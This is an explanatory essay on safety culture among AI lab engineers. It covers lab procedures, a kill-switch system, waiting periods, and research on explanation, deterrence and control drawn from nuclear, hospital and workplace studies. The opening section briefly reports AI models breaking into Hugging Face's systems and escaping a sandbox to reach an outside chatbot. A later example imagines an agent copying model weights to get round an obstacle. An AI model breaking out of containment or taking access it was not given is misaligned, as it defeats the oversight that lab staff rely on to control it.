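# Safety culture among mission-driven AI engineers: explanation, fear, incentives and loyalty

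## What safety rules ask of AI engineers, and what safety culture means

Safety culture is the set of shared habits and priorities that determine how an organisation treats safety in practice. Nuclear safety experts coined the term after the 1986 Chernobyl reactor accident. It is now a practical concern for frontier AI labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, which require staff to follow procedures meant to prevent harm. An engineer at OpenAI, for example, must wait until a newly trained model has passed a safety review before using it for everyday work, even if the model would do the job much faster. Staff can also lose access to a model they already use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that failed during limited internal use in ways the company's tests had missed. OpenAI cut off access, added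 new tests and closer monitoring, and then restored access in part.

Such a wait delays the engineer's work immediately, while its benefit is an accident that does not happen, which nobody can point to. Nuclear plants and armies have long faced the question of what makes people follow a rule that slows them down when no one is looking. The problem is harder in AI labs because the engineers are skilled, highly paid, hard to replace and often convinced that their work matters to the world. Such people have the confidence to decide that a rule does not fit their case, and their employer has good reason not to dismiss them for it.

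### What the labs require in late 2026

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, gives the fullest account of one lab's procedures. It describes three stages: research, in which staff train and test a model; internal deployment, in which employees use it for practical work; and external deployment, in which the company releases it to outside people and organisations. OpenAI reviews the model's safety before moving it to the next stage. An internal Safety Advisory Group may examine the decision, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the process. As written, the procedure meets a July recommendation in Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which urged OpenAI to assess the risks of internal use before a model spread widely among staff.

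During research, OpenAI keeps models in sandboxes, sealed environments that restrict what a program can do, and cuts the surrounding computers off from the internet. It banned live internet access after several of its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an internal test in July. It also cut back standing privileges (access rights that stay open all the time), according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). In August, teams still had not moved many research jobs to more secure environments.

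The limits on a model loosen once it is deployed internally. Employees can then give it access to the wider internet and to OpenAI's Slack messages, code and internal infrastructure, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. At this stage, OpenAI relies more on the model's own training and on live monitoring. Much must also depend on what each employee chooses to connect.

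OpenAI has since centralised the power to stop a research job. Its Control Room system, which Raj (2026) describes in *Stopped in 35 secs*, gives every job an identifying number. Each time a job needs output from a model, the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. Once somebody orders a stop, the output ends within 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, every request fails too. Any research job in which a model acts as an agent, taking actions with tools, also needs an approved safety case, which is a written argument, with evidence, that the work is safe enough to go ahead.

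An incident in September explains the design. A research model found a gap in its sandbox and reached an outside chatbot. Monitoring software flagged this and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert, but the run did not stop automatically, as staff had expected it to. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes the company on the "confusion around whether it should have been stopped". Someone shut the run down manually about two and a half hours later. In August, OpenAI had told its safety, security and research teams to pause an activity if they could not show within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false. If that rule covered the September run, staff missed the deadline by about two hours, though nothing in the company's account suggests they defied the rule deliberately.

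Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, has added a different kind of rule. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will now wait 14 days before using that model in research meant to make future models more capable. The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves. Anthropic's chief executive wrote on 30 November that the company needed to "slow down enough to navigate" the present stretch of AI development "safely" (Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). The same essay recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days, four to six times as long, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* points out. Fourteen days is still a real sacrifice, because METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help.

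Whether the waiting period applies depends on the purpose of the work, which makes it hard to enforce. If engineers may use the new model for other tasks during those two weeks, each must judge whether a given piece of debugging counts as capability research. According to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Anthropic also assesses significant new training methods for safety before adopting them and has built highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models.

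The summer's pauses came while both companies were reportedly preparing to sell shares at trillion-dollar valuations (Fortune, 2026). Both have acknowledged that pausing puts them at a competitive disadvantage, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). The table lists the main pauses of the second half of 2026.

| When | Lab | What stopped | For how long | Reason the lab gave | Source |
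|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By July | OpenAI | Staff access to a model for long tasks | Until new tests and monitoring were ready | Failures that earlier tests had missed | OpenAI |
| Summer | Anthropic | Training of unreleased models | Several weeks | Two incidents, one of them in a UK government test | Fortune |
| August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning (training by reward) on models meant for release | Two weeks; the largest run stayed on hold | The Hugging Face incident, and signs that a coming model had critical hacking ability | Help Net Security |
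| From 20 September | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days | A research model had reached the internet | IT之家 |
| November to January | Anthropic | Pre-training (the first, longest phase) of its next model | At least six weeks | More time for safeguards; no incident | Lotz |

These stops change people's jobs as well as their schedules. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff, mostly from its training and model-running teams, to alignment, security and monitoring. In November it began moving more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders. OpenAI said in August that the new standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Monitoring alone adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. Anthropic warned investors that pauses could postpone revenue and leave it behind competitors, according to Hindustan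 Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026).

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* also counts an intentional breach of the company's AI safety policies as misconduct that colleagues can report. Software can enforce some of the rules without anyone's goodwill, since Control Room can terminate a job whether or not the researcher agrees. But software cannot ensure that people report awkward test results honestly in the safety case or read it carefully. OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and concedes that it will struggle to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

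### Where the term safety culture comes from

The nuclear industry had run into the same limit decades earlier. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), a panel of experts that advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), introduced the term "safety culture" in its 1986 report on the review meeting that followed Chernobyl. Its 1988 report treated safety culture as a basic principle of management. The industry quickly adopted the term, though neither report had settled its meaning.

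INSAG's *Safety Culture* (IAEA, 1991) defines safety culture as the "assembly of characteristics and attitudes" in organisations and individuals through which safety issues at a nuclear plant get, "as an overriding priority", "the attention warranted by their significance". In INSAG's account, management is responsible for a framework of policies, clear responsibilities, training and review, and staff at every level are responsible for how they respond to it. INSAG held that good practices are not enough if people apply them "mechanically", because the work also requires alertness, thought, full knowledge, sound judgement and a sense of accountability.

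The panel expected every organisation to read this and reply, "But this is what we do already". It therefore added questions that an assessor could ask staff, including whether they follow procedures strictly even when quicker methods are available, whether they stop and think when something unforeseen happens, whether managers and colleagues respect a good attitude to safety, and whether staff suggest improvements on their own initiative. The question about quicker methods applies directly to an engineer who could use a faster model while a review is still pending.

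The 1991 report is limited as evidence. It contains no experiment and records the agreed view of a panel of experts, who said there was no consensus on the term's meaning. Its definition also covers only good cultures, whereas later usage is mostly neutral and allows for bad ones. IAEA (1998) conceded that nobody had adequately summarised how to apply the idea in practice. The agency nevertheless kept the central claim. In the foreword to IAEA (2002), its director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, wrote that engineered safeguards and formal systems are essential, and that winning the workforce's commitment is "equally important".

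INSAG wrote mainly for the people who operate reactors, because their conduct affects plant safety most directly, and it gave research organisations only a few lines. In an AI lab, the same person may design a model, run its training and then use it for daily work. INSAG's questions for reactor operators therefore apply to people in AI labs whom it would have counted as researchers.

### From climate to accidents

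INSAG's account doesn't explain what makes staff respond to a company's framework, and they may not respond even to an excellent one. Industrial psychologists had begun studying that problem earlier, using a narrower, measurable idea called safety climate, which is what staff say in surveys about how much safety counts where they work.

The Israeli psychologist Dov Zohar published the founding study in 1980, based on a 40-item questionnaire given to workers in 20 Israeli industrial companies. Workers in the same company largely agreed with one another, and companies that scored higher tended to have safety programmes that inspectors judged more effective. The scores depended most on whether workers thought management cared about safety and whether they thought safety was relevant to production. Cooper and Phillips (2004), in *Exploratory analysis of the safety climate and safety behavior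 relationship*, place the study at the start of a long line of work on survey instruments.

In a later definition, Zohar and Luria (2005) treat climate as the shared interpretation that staff make of policies, procedures and practices "as indicators of desired role behavior". People watch what their organisation does and infer how they are expected to behave. Zohar and Luria also distinguish the climate of a whole company from that of a single work group, and the two can differ. For example, a team may read an essay in which the chief executive announces a waiting period, but see their team leader sigh whenever somebody mentions it.

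Climate is also distinct from personal opinion. In a review of the field, Griffin and Curcuruto say that climate perceptions are descriptive, whereas attitudes to safety are judgements that involve feeling. An engineer can think reviews are pointless and still accurately report that nobody on the team can skip one.

Mark Griffin and Andrew Neal connected climate to behaviour in 2000. They joined research on how people perceive their workplace to theories of individual job performance, and the result is a chain:

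1. Staff form a view of how seriously their organisation takes safety from its general policies, its formal procedures and its everyday practices. This is the climate.
2. Climate affects two things in each person. Safety knowledge is knowing how to do the work safely, and safety motivation is being willing to make the effort.
3. Knowledge and motivation together produce two kinds of behaviour. Safety compliance means doing the required steps, such as waiting for the review. Safety participation means voluntary acts that make work safer, such as reporting a fault or questioning a plan.
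4. Behaviour, in turn, affects how many accidents happen.

If Griffin and Neal are right, a new policy or a speech from the chief executive changes behaviour only to the extent that it changes what people know or are willing to do. The survey evidence is consistent with this. *Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley and colleagues, 2009) pooled earlier studies and found that knowledge and motivation had the strongest ties to safe behaviour, with climate close behind.

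The chain also helps to sort failures. OpenAI's two and a half hours in September look like a gap in knowledge, since people had seen the alert but were unsure what it required them to do. Clearer instructions or an automatic stop can fix that, but neither would help with an engineer who knows the rule and thinks following it would waste two weeks.

Levels of compliance and participation can differ because the two respond to different things. A manager can list the required steps, check them and punish omissions, or have software block anyone who skips them. Compliance may then be close to perfect even among people who don't care about the purpose. Nobody can write a similar list for participation, because its value often lies in noticing what the list left out. Workers who fear blame may complete every form but not report a fault that the forms don't cover.

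Engineers can also be high on participation and low on compliance, in Griffin and Neal's terms, and this is perhaps the likelier danger among gifted and committed ones. Someone may report faults, argue about risks at every meeting and write better tests in the evenings, then skip a review because long experience makes them sure that this particular model is harmless. Colleagues may well regard that person as the most safety-minded member of the team.

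A survey or audit that covers only one of the two behaviours will give a misleading picture of both kinds of workforce. Compliance is also much easier to audit, because a lab can count the jobs that ran without an approved safety case but not the researchers who noticed a weak point in a sandbox and did not mention it.

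## Explaining the purpose of a rule

In Griffin and Neal's chain, a company changes behaviour by changing what staff know or what they are willing to do. Telling people what a rule is for might do both, and it costs almost nothing. The US Army showed wartime recruits films about why the country was fighting, and the physicist Richard Feynman recalled that technicians at Los Alamos worked much faster once they learned what their calculations were for. Psychologists have since tested the effect of explaining a purpose in controlled experiments, mostly within self-determination theory, an account of human motivation that Edward Deci and Richard Ryan of the University of Rochester began to develop in the 1970s.

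### From obeying to agreeing

Deci and Ryan care more about what kind of motivation a person has, whereas many psychologists treat motivation as a quantity. One engineer may wait for a safety review because skipping it could cost a bonus, and another because reviews catch faults. Both wait while a manager is watching, but Deci and Ryan would expect only the engineer who values the review to keep waiting after the manager leaves.

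Internalisation is the process by which an outside demand becomes a person's own reason for acting. Gagné and Deci (2005) point out in *Self-determination theory and work motivation* that an earlier version of the theory was hard to apply to workplaces because it had only two kinds of motivation, interest in the task and outside inducement. In *The "What" and "Why" of Goal Pursuits*, Deci and Ryan (2000) therefore divide outside motives into four types, according to how far a person has internalised them. The table applies these types to waiting for a review.

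| Type of motive | Why the engineer waits | What the theory predicts once outside pressure stops |
|---|---|---|
| External | To keep a bonus or avoid a reprimand | The waiting soon stops |
| Introjected | To avoid guilt, or to feel like a responsible person | The waiting lasts longer but is unstable |
| Identified | Because reviews catch faults that the engineer wants caught | The waiting lasts |
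| Integrated | Because catching faults also fits the engineer's other values and sense of self | The waiting lasts, with little inner conflict |

In introjection, the least familiar of these, people follow a rule to avoid guilt, shame or wounded pride rather than punishment by others, and they still don't much want to follow it. *Need Satisfaction and the Self-Regulation of Learning* (Deci, Ryan and Williams, 1996) gives the example of a girl who studies hard for a biology exam, although nobody is forcing her, because she feels she has to prove herself and live up to her family's standards. Her teacher would have no complaint. Similarly, a manager who watches two engineers wait for a review can't tell whether they are waiting out of guilt or because they agree with the rule.

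The difference between introjected and identified motives may only show after a mistake. In a study of schoolchildren that Deci and Ryan cite, both went with trying hard, but introjected motives also went with anxiety and poor coping with failure, while identified motives went with enjoyment and better coping. If adults are similar, an engineer with an introjected motive, who follows the rules in order to feel responsible, has a reason to hide breaking one.

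Agreeing with a rule does not make it interesting to follow. In Deci and Ryan's scheme, even a fully integrated motive is still a means to an end, so an engineer can believe that reviews are essential and find every one of them tedious.

Vansteenkiste, Aelterman and colleagues (2018) warn in *Fostering Personal Meaning and Self-relevance* against treating the types of motive in the table as stages. People often have several types at once, and nobody has to pass through fear to reach agreement. The researchers know of no evidence that behaviour people adopt under pressure becomes a willing habit when the pressure ends, and they note that pressure can provoke defiance. This research therefore does not support a lab's plan to enforce a new rule now and win agreement later.

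According to the theory, satisfying three psychological needs moves people towards agreement. Slemp, Field and Ryan (2024) define autonomy as experiencing one's behaviour as "self-endorsed and volitional", competence as feeling effective, and relatedness as feeling care and connection with others. Autonomy in this sense is compatible with strict rules, because a person can endorse them. Competence includes understanding the reasoning behind a rule and being able to follow it, so a good explanation ought to support competence directly.

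People can partly internalise a rule if they feel able to follow it and connected to the people around them. A new employee who likes the team and knows how to write a safety case may write one to please the team. For full internalisation, Deci and Ryan think people also need room to think the rule over, endorse it freely and even modify it where necessary. A company that announces a finished rule with its reasons offers only part of that.

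Some of the supporting evidence comes from professional training. Deci, Ryan and Williams describe a study of medical students on a five-month course in interviewing patients. Students who came to study more for their own reasons also endorsed the values of the course more strongly, and the change was still present two years later. Raters judged these students more attentive when they interviewed a simulated patient some months after the course. Students became more autonomous where the teaching supported autonomy, but they were not randomly assigned to teachers, so keener students may simply have seen their teachers more favourably.

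### The dot-watching experiment

Deci, Eghrari and colleagues (1994), in *Facilitating Internalization*, tested the causal claim in a laboratory. University students had to search a computer screen for random dots of light and press a key whenever they saw one, a task that was boring on purpose. The researchers varied three things in how they introduced it:

- a reason, meaning an explanation of why the activity was useful;
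- an acknowledgement that the student might well find it dull;
- wording that stressed choice and avoided phrases such as "you must".

Some students got none of these, and others got one, two or all three. After the set period, students had a free-choice period in which they could keep watching for dots or do something else. They then filled in a questionnaire about how valuable and enjoyable the task had been and how free they had felt.

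Each of the three elements increased the time students chose to spend on the task and how much they said they valued and enjoyed it. Among students who had received two or three of the elements, those who carried on longest tended to value the task and feel free. Among students who had received one or none, those who carried on longer felt less free and enjoyed the task less. Deci and colleagues interpreted the pattern in the second group as introjection, in which people keep going because they feel they ought to.

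Students who heard only the reason, in commanding language and with no acknowledgement that the task was dull, were in the group whose persistence looked grudging. A lab that adds a paragraph of justification to a curt order may likewise get engineers to wait more often without increasing their agreement with the rule.

The free-choice period is the part of the study that most resembles an engineer's unobserved work, but students gave up nothing important by watching dots for a while longer. An engineer who waits gives up the chance to use a better model on work they may love, perhaps with a deadline coming.

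A later study, *Supporting Students' Motivation, Engagement, and Learning During an Uninteresting Activity* (Jang, 2008), isolated the effect of giving a reason. Jang gave 136 undergraduates a dull 20-minute lesson and told only some of them why it was worth the effort. Those students identified more with the lesson's value, engaged more and understood the concepts better. The gap grew during the lesson because the other students' attention sagged. The nearest workplace evidence that Vansteenkiste and colleagues report is a survey at a Canadian telecommunications company. Employees who felt that managers had explained an upcoming reorganisation in a way that respected their point of view accepted it more readily 13 months later. However, the survey measured how employees perceived the explanation, and people who already favoured the change may have remembered the explanation as better than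 it was.

### Signs above the soap

For *It's Not All About Me* (2011), Adam Grant and David Hofmann ran experiments in a hospital, where staff knew the hand-washing rule and the reason for it but often ignored it. Health workers commonly wash their hands less than half as often as guidelines recommend. Grant and Hofmann suspected that the usual appeal to self-protection was part of the problem. Doctors and nurses work among infections all day but seldom catch one, and when they do, they rarely know whether unwashed hands were the cause. They can easily remember times they skipped washing and stayed well.

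The first experiment covered 66 soap and gel dispensers in a US hospital. Grant and Hofmann assigned one of three signs to each dispenser at random:

- "Hand hygiene prevents you from catching diseases."
- "Hand hygiene prevents patients from catching diseases."
- "Gel in, wash out", a slogan that hospital managers had written.

Cleaning staff who did not know the purpose of the study weighed the bags of soap and gel before and after two-week periods. The share of the contents used rose from 37% to 54% at dispensers with the patient sign. It fell from 35% to 34% at those with the sign about the reader and rose from 38% to 40% at those with the slogan. Neither of these last two changes was statistically significant.

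Soap use is an imperfect measure of how often staff wash their hands, because visitors also use soap and a few nurses may use much more than others. So nine months later, Grant and Hofmann repeated the comparison in eight other units of the hospital, which experts had sorted into four matched pairs. Trained nurses secretly counted how often staff washed before and after touching a patient. The rate rose from 81% to 89% in units with the sign about patients and stayed at 80% in units with the sign about the reader.

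The signs differed by a single word, and the observers worked covertly, so the result is some evidence of how wording affects what people do when they believe nobody is checking. The result is fragile, though. Each phase lasted two weeks, and Grant and Hofmann warn that the effects of hand-washing campaigns often fade. In the second experiment, the difference between the two groups of units after the signs went up was barely statistically significant. Doctors improved most under the patient sign, from 72% to 93%, but those figures come from 29 observations before and 28 after. Doctors in the units with the sign about themselves also improved, from 73% to 88%, based on even fewer observations.

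Nurses learned nothing new from the patient sign, because they all know that dirty hands infect patients. It seems to have worked by reminding staff, at the moment of decision, of a reason they already accepted. An AI lab could try something similar by adding a line about the people a review protects to the screen where engineers request access. That might help engineers who agree with reviews but forget the reason for them, though it would do little for those who doubt them.

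### What the pooled experiments show

Steingut, Patall and Trimble (2017) pooled 23 experiments that compared people who were given a reason for a task with people who were not. According to Vansteenkiste and colleagues' summary, giving a reason moderately increased people's sense of autonomy and how much they valued the task, and slightly increased their engagement and performance. Reasons helped more when the task was dull, as most safety procedures are. They also increased engagement more when the person giving the reason acknowledged that the task was unpleasant, which is consistent with the dot-watching experiment.

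Two of the pooled results fit poorly with self-determination theory. Giving reasons had no measurable effect on autonomous motivation (identified and integrated motives), which internalisation should increase. It also slightly reduced people's sense of competence, although few of the experiments measured that. Perhaps explaining why a task matters makes doing it badly seem worse, or implies that the listener hadn't thought of the reason. Either could irritate an engineer who takes professional pride in anticipating such points.

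Supporters of the theory can point to a much larger body of work. *We Know This Much is (Meta-Analytically) True* (Ryan, Duineveld and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 60 meta-analyses and found strong support for the theory's main claims, including in organisations. However, Ryan co-founded the theory, and the team began its search in its own databases and did not register its methods in advance. Many of the underlying studies also correlate people's reports of their own motives with their reports of their own behaviour, and a tendency to answer agreeably can inflate those correlations.

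Larger and more recent tests of wording have been less encouraging. *A global experiment on motivating social distancing during the COVID-19 pandemic* compared a short message that supported people's autonomy, a controlling message, and no message in 89 countries between April and September 2020. *The Psychological Science Accelerator's COVID-19 rapid-response dataset* reports that the controlling message increased motives of shame and social pressure compared with no message, and that the supportive one produced less defiance than the controlling one. Neither changed how much people intended to keep their distance. The motivation people already had did predict their long-term intentions.

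In *Autonomy-supportive instructional language does not enhance skill acquisition* (2024), St. Germain, McKay and colleagues had 156 people learn to stack cups at speed from instructions in either supportive or controlling language. The supportive wording brought no advantage. Stacking cups is very different from complying with safety rules, but together with the pandemic experiment, the result suggests that tone alone has little effect, and that a few sentences can't do much to sway people who have already made up their minds.

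### When a reason fails

People sometimes respond to the form of a reason without weighing its content. In 1978, the psychologist Ellen Langer and her colleagues Arthur Blank and Benzion Chanowitz described an experiment on people about to use a photocopier at the City University of New York. A researcher asked to go first and gave no reason, a real one ("because I'm in a rush") or an empty one ("because I have to make copies"). When the researcher had fewer pages than the other person, 60% agreed without a reason, 93% with the empty one and 94% with the real one. When the researcher had more pages, which made the favour larger, 24% agreed whether they heard no reason or the empty one, and 42% agreed when they heard the real one.

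The study tested a single request from a stranger on 120 participants in six groups, so the exact percentages deserve little weight, but the pattern still matters for labs. A stock phrase may be enough to get people to tick a box, so high compliance with easy rules is weak evidence that staff find the explanations convincing. Waiting two weeks for a better model is a large favour to ask, and people are more likely to examine the reason for it. In Langer's experiment, most people refused the large favour even when the reason was good.

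A vague reason can do a different kind of harm. Vansteenkiste and colleagues describe a physical education class in which students were told that a new activity was "important for their future". The students felt more guilt about not trying, but did not come to see the activity as relevant to them. Adding reasons may not help either. In another of their studies, people who were told that reading about recycling would save them money and help the community were less absorbed in the text, and did worse, than people who were told only about the community. A lab that defends a review as good for both the public and the share price may weaken the argument that its most committed staff care about.

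Mixed reasons also make people suspicious. Engineers who hear of a pause while their company prepares to sell shares may wonder whether it is aimed at the public, investors or regulators. None of these experiments tested how people react when they think a stated reason is false, but the theory gives some guidance. Vansteenkiste and colleagues argue that students feel controlled when a teacher justifies a rule by saying that higher authorities imposed it, because the reason matters only to somebody else. Telling engineers "Legal requires it" could have the same effect, even when it is true.

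People are harder to convince that a rule matters when the harm it prevents is rare. An engineer who has skipped twenty reviews without consequence has twenty pieces of evidence that reviews don't matter, just as the doctors in Grant and Hofmann's account could recall many times when they hadn't washed their hands and no illness had followed. Drawing attention to patients seems to have avoided this problem, because people overestimate their own safety more than other people's, and patients are visibly vulnerable. Hospital staff see patients every day, but the people a stolen or badly behaved AI model might hurt are strangers, and often nobody can say who they are. Grant and Hofmann wondered whether a sign about "the patient in this room" would work better than one about patients in general, since people more readily help one person than many. For a lab, a real incident with a named victim,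 such as the break-in at Hugging Face, comes closer to that than an appeal to humanity.

Explanation has been tested least on experts who think the rule is mistaken. The dot-watchers found their task dull, and the hospital staff found washing inconvenient, but neither group had technical grounds to think the instruction was wrong. An expert can have such grounds, and may know more than the person explaining the rule, so each reason given is something the expert can dispute. An Anthropic engineer who is told that a 14-day wait is needed to slow down self-improvement can reply that the chief executive recommends at least 60 days, and ask what 14 achieves.

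In 1847 Ignaz Semmelweis required staff at the Vienna General Hospital to wash their hands, and deaths from childbed fever fell from 18.3% to 1.3%, according to Grant and Hofmann. Many leading doctors wrongly rejected the practice. Germ theory came later, and Semmelweis had no explanation that fitted the medicine of the day. The requirement saved lives before those who had to follow it understood why, so a lab cannot make every safety rule wait until its best engineers agree. But the lab does need some way to find out whether an objecting engineer is right, and a one-way explanation does not provide that.

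### One rule, three notices

Suppose a lab decides that nobody may have standing access to the weights of its strongest model. Engineers must instead request access for each job, and that access ends when the job does. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the company's monitoring. The example is invented but resembles OpenAI's cut in standing privileges.

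A rule can be given as a bare order, such as "Standing access to model weights ends on Monday. Request access for each job." The engineer knows exactly what to do, and software can enforce most of it. But the order does not cover an engineer who saves a copy of the weights to a temporary disk during an approved job to avoid asking again next week. That engineer did request access, and has no reason to think the copy matters.

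**As a slogan.** "Security is everyone's responsibility. Help us protect our weights." This is like the physical education class example. Nobody disagrees with the slogan, but it doesn't help anyone work out whether a copy of the weights on a temporary disk is a problem. It may make people who believe in the company's purpose feel some guilt or pride, and so take some care for a while. It also tells security-minded engineers something obvious, which may be enough to annoy them. Vansteenkiste and colleagues suspect this effect but haven't tested it.

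This announcement explains a new rule by describing the failure it prevents: "Standing access to model weights ends on Monday. An AI agent running under your login can open whatever you can open, including overnight. An agent looking for a way around an obstacle, or anyone who steals your login, can copy the weights, and we have no way of getting a copy back. You will have to request access for every job, which we know is a nuisance. Please delete temporary copies too, because an agent can read those."

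This notice uses what worked in the experiments. It gives a specific reason, which may be new to some readers and concerns harm beyond the engineer's own career, and it describes the rule's drawbacks. An engineer who understands the reason can handle cases the rule's author forgot, such as a backup or a half-trained version of the model, because they know what an intruder would look for. Judging by the pooled experiments, the notice would probably work modestly better than the bare order, and the lab would still want software to close the access automatically.

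Explaining a rule gives people the means to argue themselves out of it. An engineer who never runs agents overnight may decide that the danger does not exist in their case and keep a copy on the temporary disk. The notice therefore has to explain why people can't grant themselves exceptions. Someone whose login has been stolen usually doesn't know it, so everything looks safe to them.

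## Threats, monitoring and punishment

Deterrence does not depend on agreement. An engineer who finds the explanation for a rule unconvincing may still delete a temporary copy of the weights, because getting caught with it could end their career. The economist Gary Becker modelled this reasoning mathematically in 1968, treating a potential offender as someone who weighs the gain from an offence against the likelihood and size of the punishment. Critics argue that surveillance and threats weaken people's own willingness to follow rules, so an employer may get less compliance wherever it isn't looking.

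### A simple model of compliance

The model below is an illustration with invented figures. A person complies with a rule when

c ≤ pF + m

Here c is the cost of complying, p is the chance of getting caught, F is the penalty, and m is the person's own wish to comply, measured by the money they would give up to follow the rule for its own sake. The expected penalty is pF, so a 2% chance of losing $30,000 counts as a loss of $600.

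Suppose that waiting for a safety review costs an engineer $1,200 in delayed work.

| Chance of getting caught (p) | Penalty (F) | Own wish to comply (m) | pF + m | What the engineer does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $30,000 | $0 | $600 | Skips the review |
| 4% | $30,000 | $0 | $1,200 | Waits |
| 2% | $60,000 | $0 | $1,200 | Waits |
| 2% | $30,000 | $600 | $1,200 | Waits |
| 0% | $30,000 | $600 | $600 | Skips the review |

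A lab can get an engineer who doesn't care about the rule to wait by doubling either the chance of getting caught or the penalty. An engineer who would give up $600 to follow the rule waits without any extra checks. If there is no chance of getting caught, the penalty makes no difference, and only an engineer who would give up the full $1,200 to follow the rule will wait.

The table treats m as fixed, which critics of deterrence dispute. Raising p from 2% to 4% adds $600 to the expected penalty. If the engineer resents the extra checks so much that m drops by more than $600, the lab gets less compliance than before.

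Even a smaller drop in m can do damage, because a lab sets p separately for each rule, while resentment may lower m for all of them. Suppose nobody can detect the temporary copy of the weights, and deleting it costs $200 of effort. An engineer with an m of $600 deletes it. If closer checks on reviews cut m to $100, the engineer leaves the copy on the disk but still waits for every review, because the expected penalty alone is now $1,200. An audit of reviews alone would therefore show full compliance.

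People seldom know p and often don't calculate at all. The model also doesn't apply where software makes a breach impossible, as when OpenAI's Control Room cuts off a job.

### What inspections achieve

Workplace safety inspections provide good evidence for enforcement because inspectors choose some of their targets at random. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces in California with 409 similar ones that inspectors had not visited. Relative to the comparison group, injury rates fell 9.4% and the cost of injuries fell 26%. Michaels (2012), who then ran the federal regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), writes in *OSHA saves lives and jobs* that the drop in injuries covers the four years after an inspection. Levine, Toffel and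 Johnson found no sign that inspected firms lost jobs or sales, or were more likely to close.

The true effects could be considerably smaller or larger, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 2% to 18% for injuries and from 8% to 51% for costs. The comparison was also less random than the title suggests. In its review of the study, the U.S. Department of Labor points out that the researchers did not have the list from which inspectors had drawn their targets, so they had to build a comparison group by matching firms on industry, region and other features. The department rated the evidence as moderate, though it noted that injuries had followed similar trends in both groups before the inspections.

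The same three researchers later studied a true lottery, which OSHA had used to decide which of the country's most hazardous workplaces to inspect. The study covered 13,251 workplaces. According to Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, workplaces that OSHA drew had 3% fewer injuries serious enough to keep someone off work, and those it inspected had 4% fewer. Neither figure quite reached statistical significance. Both probably understate the effect, because within three years OSHA also inspected 24% of the workplaces it had not drawn. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, put the effect at 9%, or 2.4 fewer serious injuries per inspection over five years. An inspection cost OSHA about $3,400, so even the lower estimates look like good value.

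The reason inspections work is less clear. An inspector can fine a company but can also point out a hazard that managers had overlooked, so some of the benefit may come from knowledge rather than fear. A manager usually decides how to respond, and can put a guard on a machine once to protect everyone who uses it afterwards. The studies therefore provide little evidence about whether a worker on the night shift keeps to a tedious procedure. For an AI lab, they support outside inspection of the things a company controls, such as sandboxes and access systems, more than watching individual engineers.

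Johnson and colleagues also estimate that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where inspections would do the most good. A lab could concentrate its audits on the jobs that could do the most harm. It would have to rely more on judgement, though, because OSHA had years of injury records and there have been few serious AI accidents so far.

### The hidden costs of control

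The best-known experiment on how control affects motivation is in *The Hidden Costs of Control* (Falk and Kosfeld, 2006). It is a game between an agent and a principal, who stand in for a worker and a boss. In one version, the agent starts with 120 points and the principal with none. The principal first chooses whether to demand at least 10 points or set no minimum. The agent then decides how many points to give away, and the principal receives two for each one given.

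Most agents gave less when the principal demanded at least 10 than when they were free to choose, although the demand would have made a purely selfish agent give 10 instead of nothing. Most of those who reacted badly said they saw the demand as a sign of distrust.

In *Legitimacy of Control*, Schnedler and Vadovic (2007) repeated this version with students at the University of Mannheim. About 37% of agents gave less under control, and 18% cut their gift by 10 points or more. This reaction lowered principals' earnings by 6.88 points on average, but the minimum also forced ungenerous agents to give something, which raised earnings by 8.31 points. The net gain of 1.43 points was too small to distinguish from zero, so control did not leave principals worse off, unlike in the original version.

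*The Hidden Costs of Control*, an entry in FORRT's database of replications, lists another attempt, in which Ziegelmeyer and colleagues (2012) ran the experiment four more times. The entry records the outcome as mixed, although the team "largely" confirmed that hidden costs exist. So some people do give less when someone controls them, but it is much less certain that control does more harm than good.

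Schnedler and Vadovic also tried to explain the reaction by assuming that people feel guilty when they give less than they think the other person expects. An agent who gives x points and believes that the principal expects μ feels guilt worth θ × 2(μ − x) when x is below μ. The 2 is there because the principal loses two points for each point withheld, and θ measures how prone the agent is to guilt. If θ is at least ½, withholding a point saves the agent one point but adds at least one point's worth of guilt, so the agent gives what they think the principal expects. A minimum of 10 points then reduces giving only if the agent takes it as a sign that the principal expects less.

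If that is right, control should do less harm when agents have some other explanation for it. Schnedler and Vadovic tested two such explanations. In one version, there was a 50% chance that a selfish computer program would replace the agent, so the minimum was not aimed at the agent alone. Only 9% of agents gave less under control. In the other, agents could take points from the principal as well as give them, and control only ruled out taking. Here 11% gave less. Most principals seem to have anticipated this, since they imposed control in 32 of 33 cases in the first version and 32 of 36 in the second, compared with 23 of 33 in the original. *Hidden Costs of Control Under Aligned Monetary Incentives* likewise reports smaller hidden costs when control takes the form of impersonal rules.

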